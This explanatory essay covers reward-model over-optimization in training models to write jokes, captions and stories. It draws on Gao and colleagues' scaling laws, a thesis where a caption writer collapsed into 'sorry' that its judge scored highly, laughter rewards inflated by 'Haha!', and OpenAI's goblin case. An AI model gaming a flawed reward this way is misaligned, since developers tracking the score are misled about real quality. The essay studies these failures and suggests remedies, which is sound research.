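A reward model can score nearly every joke in a test set accurately and still be bad for training a model to write jokes. Suppose it scores 999 of every 1,000 jokes accurately and gives the other one an absurdly high score, perhaps because that joke ends in "Haha!" The flaw hardly affects pairwise accuracy. But if a program writes 1,000 jokes and submits the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) that the winner is a joke with an inflated score. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because once the program happens to use the trick, it is rewarded each time it repeats it.

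This is a case of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, a LessWrong forum post, describes training a model to write jokes that another language model would score as funny, and one reader commented "Goodhart's law!" Filmmakers who recut a film to raise its test-screening scores run a similar risk, but they try a handful of versions, while a model in training tries many thousands.

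### How quality rises and then falls

Part of the problem is that some jokes get high scores by luck. Suppose that the true quality of jokes and the reward model's errors follow independent bell curves, each with a standard deviation of one point, which would give the model a pairwise accuracy of 75%. A joke that scores two points above average would then be expected to be only one point better than average, because half of its lead comes from error. High scores therefore overstate quality, but the top-scoring joke is still the most likely to be the best, because expected quality rises with the score.

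Quality can fall when optimization produces text unlike anything the raters judged. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the length readers would want.

To measure the whole effect, Gao and colleagues used best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They tracked how far this moves the output away from the starting model's, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n it is

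KL = ln n − (n − 1) / n.

If d is the square root of this number, the true quality of the chosen answers, counted from the starting model's average, follows the curve

R = d(α − βd).

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down. Quality peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α / β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where R = 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, and the gain is gone at d = 4.

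| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True quality (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

With these values, choosing the best of 16 answers captures 90% of the gain. The gain would disappear if the choice were made from 24 million answers, but nobody would generate that many. Picking the best of a modest batch is therefore fairly safe. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model because each step builds on the last. The table doesn't apply to it, because its curve has a different form, R = d(α − β ln d), and the same distance from the starting model doesn't mean the same amount of optimization in both methods.

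Gao and colleagues based their best-of-n curve on data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. But their "true quality" was the score of a larger reward model, used in place of people because human ratings on that scale would have cost too much. That model also produced the labels used to train the smaller reward models. They acknowledge that this setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want, which may be the bigger problem for humor.

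Developers can also train a writing model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this method also leads to over-optimization, with much the same rise and fall. It also found that correcting for length, the best-known shortcut, did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

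### A caption writer that learned to say "sorry"

The most detailed test with humor is a master's thesis from Gothenburg, *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (Lange, 2026). Lange trained a reward model on New Yorker caption contest votes, then used its scores to train a second model to write captions. The reward model, which Lange calls the humor judge, took both the cartoon and the caption as input. Its pairwise accuracy was 64.7% on 47 held-out cartoons.

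A language model with 4 billion parameters wrote captions from a written description of each cartoon. Lange first fine-tuned it on the top-rated tenth of human captions, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for a high score from the judge, for a second score meant to capture surprise, or for a mixture of both. The surprise score was high when a caption was hard to predict from the cartoon's description but the description was easy to guess from the caption.

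At a low learning rate, which means small training steps, between 71% and 74% of the writer model's captions were identical to those it wrote before reinforcement learning, and the judge's average score barely changed. When Lange raised the learning rate, the scores went up, but the model gave all 44 cartoons in the validation set the same caption. Depending on the version, this was blank space, "myth myth myth", or "Looks more like an miracle than an miracle". Versions trained on the surprise score produced "sorry" repeated 44 times, which may mean once for each cartoon.

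The judge scored such strings above the 44 different captions that the writer had produced before reinforcement learning. The judge had been trained only on captions that people had submitted to a contest, so it had not learned that "sorry" is a bad caption. When the writer was rewarded by the judge alone, its average score rose from 0.85 to 1.09, and a developer who watched only that number would have thought the training had succeeded.

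To check whether the training program was at fault, Lange replaced the humor score with a simple reward for captions above a minimum length. The caption-writing model easily learned to earn that reward. Two other training algorithms also failed to make the captions funnier, so the humor scores were more likely the problem.

Lange also tried, unsuccessfully, to repair the judge by adding empty captions, repeated words and strings of punctuation to its training data, all labeled as worthless. The judge learned to tell this junk from real captions 99.9% of the time, but its accuracy on human captions fell from 81% to 62%, and repeated "sorry" still scored higher than natural captions. (The 81% is well above the judge's accuracy on test captions, and Lange doesn't explain the difference.) The judge also gave lower scores to captions containing an @ sign, apparently because some entrants had left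 their names in the text.

Lange then asked 46 people to rank three captions for each of 20 cartoons, which gave 920 rankings. One caption came from the top tenth of human entries, one from the caption-writing model before reinforcement learning, and one from a slowly trained version of that model that had not collapsed.

| Source of caption | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.4% | 12.6% |
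| Writer before reinforcement learning | 18.9% | 41.9% |
| Writer after reinforcement learning | 14.7% | 45.4% |

In direct comparison, people ranked the earlier version above the later one 51.8% of the time, which is consistent with no difference. The rankings show no benefit from slow training, but they don't measure how bad the collapsed versions were.

People preferred the trained writer's caption to the human one only 21% of the time, whereas the judge had preferred it in about 60% of such comparisons. Part of the gap arises because people saw only highly rated human captions, while the judge was tested on a wider sample. Even so, the judge very likely overrated this writer.

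The thesis reports one project by one author, using small models. The caption-writing model wasn't given the cartoons in the main experiments, although a version that was also did badly. Its training also started from imitations of already successful captions, where the judge model was weakest. Lange doesn't claim that reinforcement learning can't work for humor, and a larger caption-writing model with a better judge model might well do better.

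### Rewarding predicted laughter

Larson's reward, which was the predicted probability of a laugh rather than a rating, also had an obvious weakness. Adding "Haha!" to the end of a reply typically multiplied that probability by nearly 600, and adding a laughing emoji raised it almost as much. Laughter from the other speaker also raised the score of the chatbot's next reply, whether or not the chatbot had said anything funny.

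Larson removed laughter from both speakers' messages before scoring them. This worked for the expressions on the filter's list, but three emoji and the emoticon "xD" were not on it, and each still multiplied the predicted laughter by 80 or more. Those four could be added, but the list might still miss others. If laughing along is sometimes part of what makes a reply funny to people, the filter also removes something the score should count. Larson didn't test this.

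Larson planted all these cues deliberately. The chatbot didn't find them during training, and the unlisted expressions stayed rare in its replies. So a score that can be exploited won't necessarily be exploited, at least in short training runs. But the chatbot didn't become much funnier either, even by the laughter score, and no people rated its conversations. Over three runs, Larson combined the laughter score with checks that the chatbot stayed on topic, didn't repeat itself and avoided certain formatting faults. In the last run, the combined score rose clearly, but the humor part rose by 0.009, short of Larson's preset target of 0.015. In the first run, about two thirds of the improvement came from fewer conversations scoring zero.

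### A playful style and its goblins

Over-optimization can also affect a commercial product in ways less obvious than a collapse. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to mention goblins so often. After GPT-5.1 was released, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. A larger increase followed with GPT-5.4.

At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including "Nerdy", which was instructed to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as common per response there as elsewhere. The instructions explain some of this. OpenAI also examined the reward it had used to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, that reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

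OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate in samples without it. The company's explanation is a loop. The reward favored playful answers, some of which contained goblins, so the model produced more goblins. Some of its answers then became training examples for later training, which made the habit stronger and more general. OpenAI found many goblins in the training data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

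The company retired the personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so its coding product needed an instruction to limit mentions of goblins.

OpenAI doesn't say how it built the reward, so we don't know whether the model was trained on raters' judgements. It also gives the increases without the starting rates, and most users might not notice a 175% rise in a very rare word. But the case shows a problem that better raters might not solve. One goblin in an answer can be charming, as OpenAI says, and a rater who sees only that answer may be right to like it. The same metaphor becomes annoying by the tenth time. A reward model that scores one answer at a time can't detect this repetition, which hurts jokes more than most kinds of writing.

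### High marks for nonsense

In theories of humor, a joke often needs a surprise that then makes sense. Surprise is much easier to measure than whether it makes sense. Larson tried a test in which a reply passed if it differed from a language model's usual prediction but resembled the model's prediction when told that a twist was coming. Twelve of 50 witty replies passed, as did 13 of 50 replies with their words shuffled at random. Adding a fluency check caught the shuffled replies but also rejected some of the witty ones, and Larson dropped the idea.

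Lange's second experiment, in which a model changed one word of a news headline, had the same problem. The reward model gave a headline about how Puerto Rican migration could shape "tree politics" 2.94 out of 3, while people had given it 0.4. Every version of the writing model also turned a headline about German police averting a terrorist attack into one about averting a terrorist toupee. The training data contained many jokes about Donald Trump's hair, and the writing model had evidently learned the word "toupee" but not when to use it.

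Large general-purpose models can be similarly misled by nonsense that sounds literary. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, started with a plain passage about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, Heilig then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding technical jargon, film noir atmosphere and references to the body, and asked OpenAI's models to rate their literary quality out of 10. The models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features turned on. One highly rated passage included the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

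Heilig tested LLM judges rather than reward models trained on readers' choices, so the result is weak evidence about how a model fitted to the right readers would behave. Heilig also wrote the nonsense on purpose, whereas over-optimization requires a writing model to find it through training. But developers increasingly use language models to grade other language models, and a model trained on such a judge's scores would be rewarded for writing this kind of nonsense. Heilig found that the effect could pass from one model version to the next. After publishing an earlier experiment, Heilig noticed that GPT had begun to call some of the test phrases a "literary experiment", and suspected that OpenAI had trained it to recognize them. If so, that would be another fix for known cases only, like Larson's list of laughs.

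Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge told AFP that it wasn't clear people are very different, since almost every form of intelligence has blind spots. *Technologies of Literature* notes that non-expert readers generally preferred AI imitations of famous poets, which lends his view some support. But those poems were simple and coherent, so their popularity doesn't show that people fall for gibberish.

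Even if people are just as easy to fool, the number of attempts matters. A writer trying to impress an editor with empty prose gets only a few, and the editor may catch on. A model in training can submit hundreds of thousands of passages to a judge whose weaknesses stay the same. Shevlin also thought that processes with little human oversight were "ripe for exploitation", and gave the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

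### Gains that readers confirmed

Some attempts succeed, and some of those successes involve only mild optimization, where the curve suggests they should occur. The story reward models of Fein and colleagues and of Xia and colleagues both helped to pick better stories from a batch. This is useful to someone with many drafts, but neither result shows what would happen if a writing model were trained against the score.

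The best evidence for full reinforcement learning comes from *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), in which Alibaba researchers trained a 72-billion-parameter model to continue stories from a plot outline and character profiles. Their reward model wrote an analysis of two continuations, then chose one. On 500 pairs, it agreed with professional screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. People then compared the trained model's stories with others on 300 new prompts.

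| Compared with | Preferred the trained writer | Tie | Preferred the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same writer before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Writer trained on a number-only reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

These margins are large, and the first matters most here because it means readers judged the stories better after the model was trained against the score. Li and colleagues don't say how many people judged the stories, who they were or how often they agreed, so it is hard to know how far the result would apply to other readers.

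This result contrasts with Lange's thesis. The two reward models had similar pairwise accuracy, 68.3% and 64.7%, yet one training run produced clearly better writing and the other produced nothing or "sorry". The accuracy figures come from different tests and aren't strictly comparable, but accuracy on existing works seems to be a poor guide to whether a score will stay reliable when a model is trained to maximize it.

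Several other differences could explain the outcome. Li and colleagues used a writer 18 times as large. Their task also left more room for improvements that have little to do with taste, such as following the outline and keeping the characters consistent, whereas a caption writer that already produces grammatical captions can improve only by being funnier. Finally, their reward model compared each story with another picked at random from the same group, and the writer got +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This prevented an odd story from earning a huge reward, as it could with an open-ended score.

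### Comparing the remedies

Fresh human ratings are the most direct remedy, since they cover whatever kind of text the writer has started to produce. Gao and colleagues calculated that if the developer stops k times at equal distances and retrains the reward model on new ratings, final quality should rise by β × d × ln k. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 4, their curve for reinforcement learning gives a quality of 2.6 with one reward model and 4.0 with four in succession. These figures come from a calculation under simplifying assumptions rather than an experiment, and the gain can't keep growing forever as the rounds get shorter.

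The ratings have to come from people. In one of Lange's experiments, the writer produced new captions in each round, but the same humor judge and surprise score ranked them every time. The first round brought a small gain, nearly all in the surprise score, and later rounds undid it.

Rubrics replace one vague question with several narrower ones, such as whether a joke refers to the picture and whether the punchline is clear. They make some cheating harder, since "Sorry" would fail almost any rubric for cartoon captions. But the model being trained may improve on whatever is easiest, as Larson's chatbot did when it cleaned up its formatting and barely got funnier. Written criteria also barely improved the accuracy of the LLM judges that Chen and colleagues tested on creative writing. I expect a rubric to work better as a minimum standard than as a measure of how funny something is.

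The evidence is stronger for judges that write out their reasoning, though it should be discounted somewhat. Li and colleagues trained two writing models by the same method, one with their reasoning reward model and the other with a number-only reward model of the same size. People preferred the one trained with the reasoning model 62.7% of the time. Li and colleagues credit the reasoning model's rich, detailed feedback, but the writing model received only the win or loss, not the analysis, so any benefit must have come from better verdicts. Their number-only model was also barely better than guessing, agreeing with the screenwriters on just 54.1% of pairs, whereas Fein and colleagues' number-only model had beaten the ones that gave reasons.

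One could also reward good reasoning directly. Vural and colleagues had a language model, which wasn't shown the right answer, check whether their caption judge's reasoning was faithful to the picture and resembled a captionist's. Their largest model still did no better than guessing on close pairs of captions. Reasoning didn't protect GPT from Heilig's nonsense either, and a model can argue fluently for a bad passage as easily as for a good one.

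Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. *HumorRank* had two language models from different developers rank nine joke writers. The rankings had a correlation of 0.889, which means they disagreed on only 2 of the 36 possible pairs. This agreement suggests that chance errors had little effect on the rankings, but it doesn't rule out weaknesses that both judges share, and judges trained on much the same internet text may share many. Adding a second score also doesn't necessarily make the first one safer. Lange had hoped that the surprise score would keep the writer from gaming the humor judge, but writers rewarded for surprise collapsed at a learning rate ten times lower than the writer rewarded by the judge did.

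Early stopping is the easiest remedy and probably the one to start with. Many developers already penalize a writer for moving too far from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping early, and did not produce better quality at a given distance from the starting point. In one of Lange's runs, even the judge's score peaked after 5% of the training and then fell. Usually, though, the score keeps rising after quality has peaked, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop.

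To check whether training is still improving the jokes, a developer could save a copy of the joke-writing model at regular intervals and have people compare its jokes with the starting model's, without knowing which is which. Around 400 independent comparisons per copy would give a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. That is too imprecise to show exactly when the jokes were best, but enough to notice when a clear advantage over the starting model has disappeared. The readers should also see ten or twenty jokes in a row from the same copy, because they can't spot a repeated subject, such as goblins, from a single joke.
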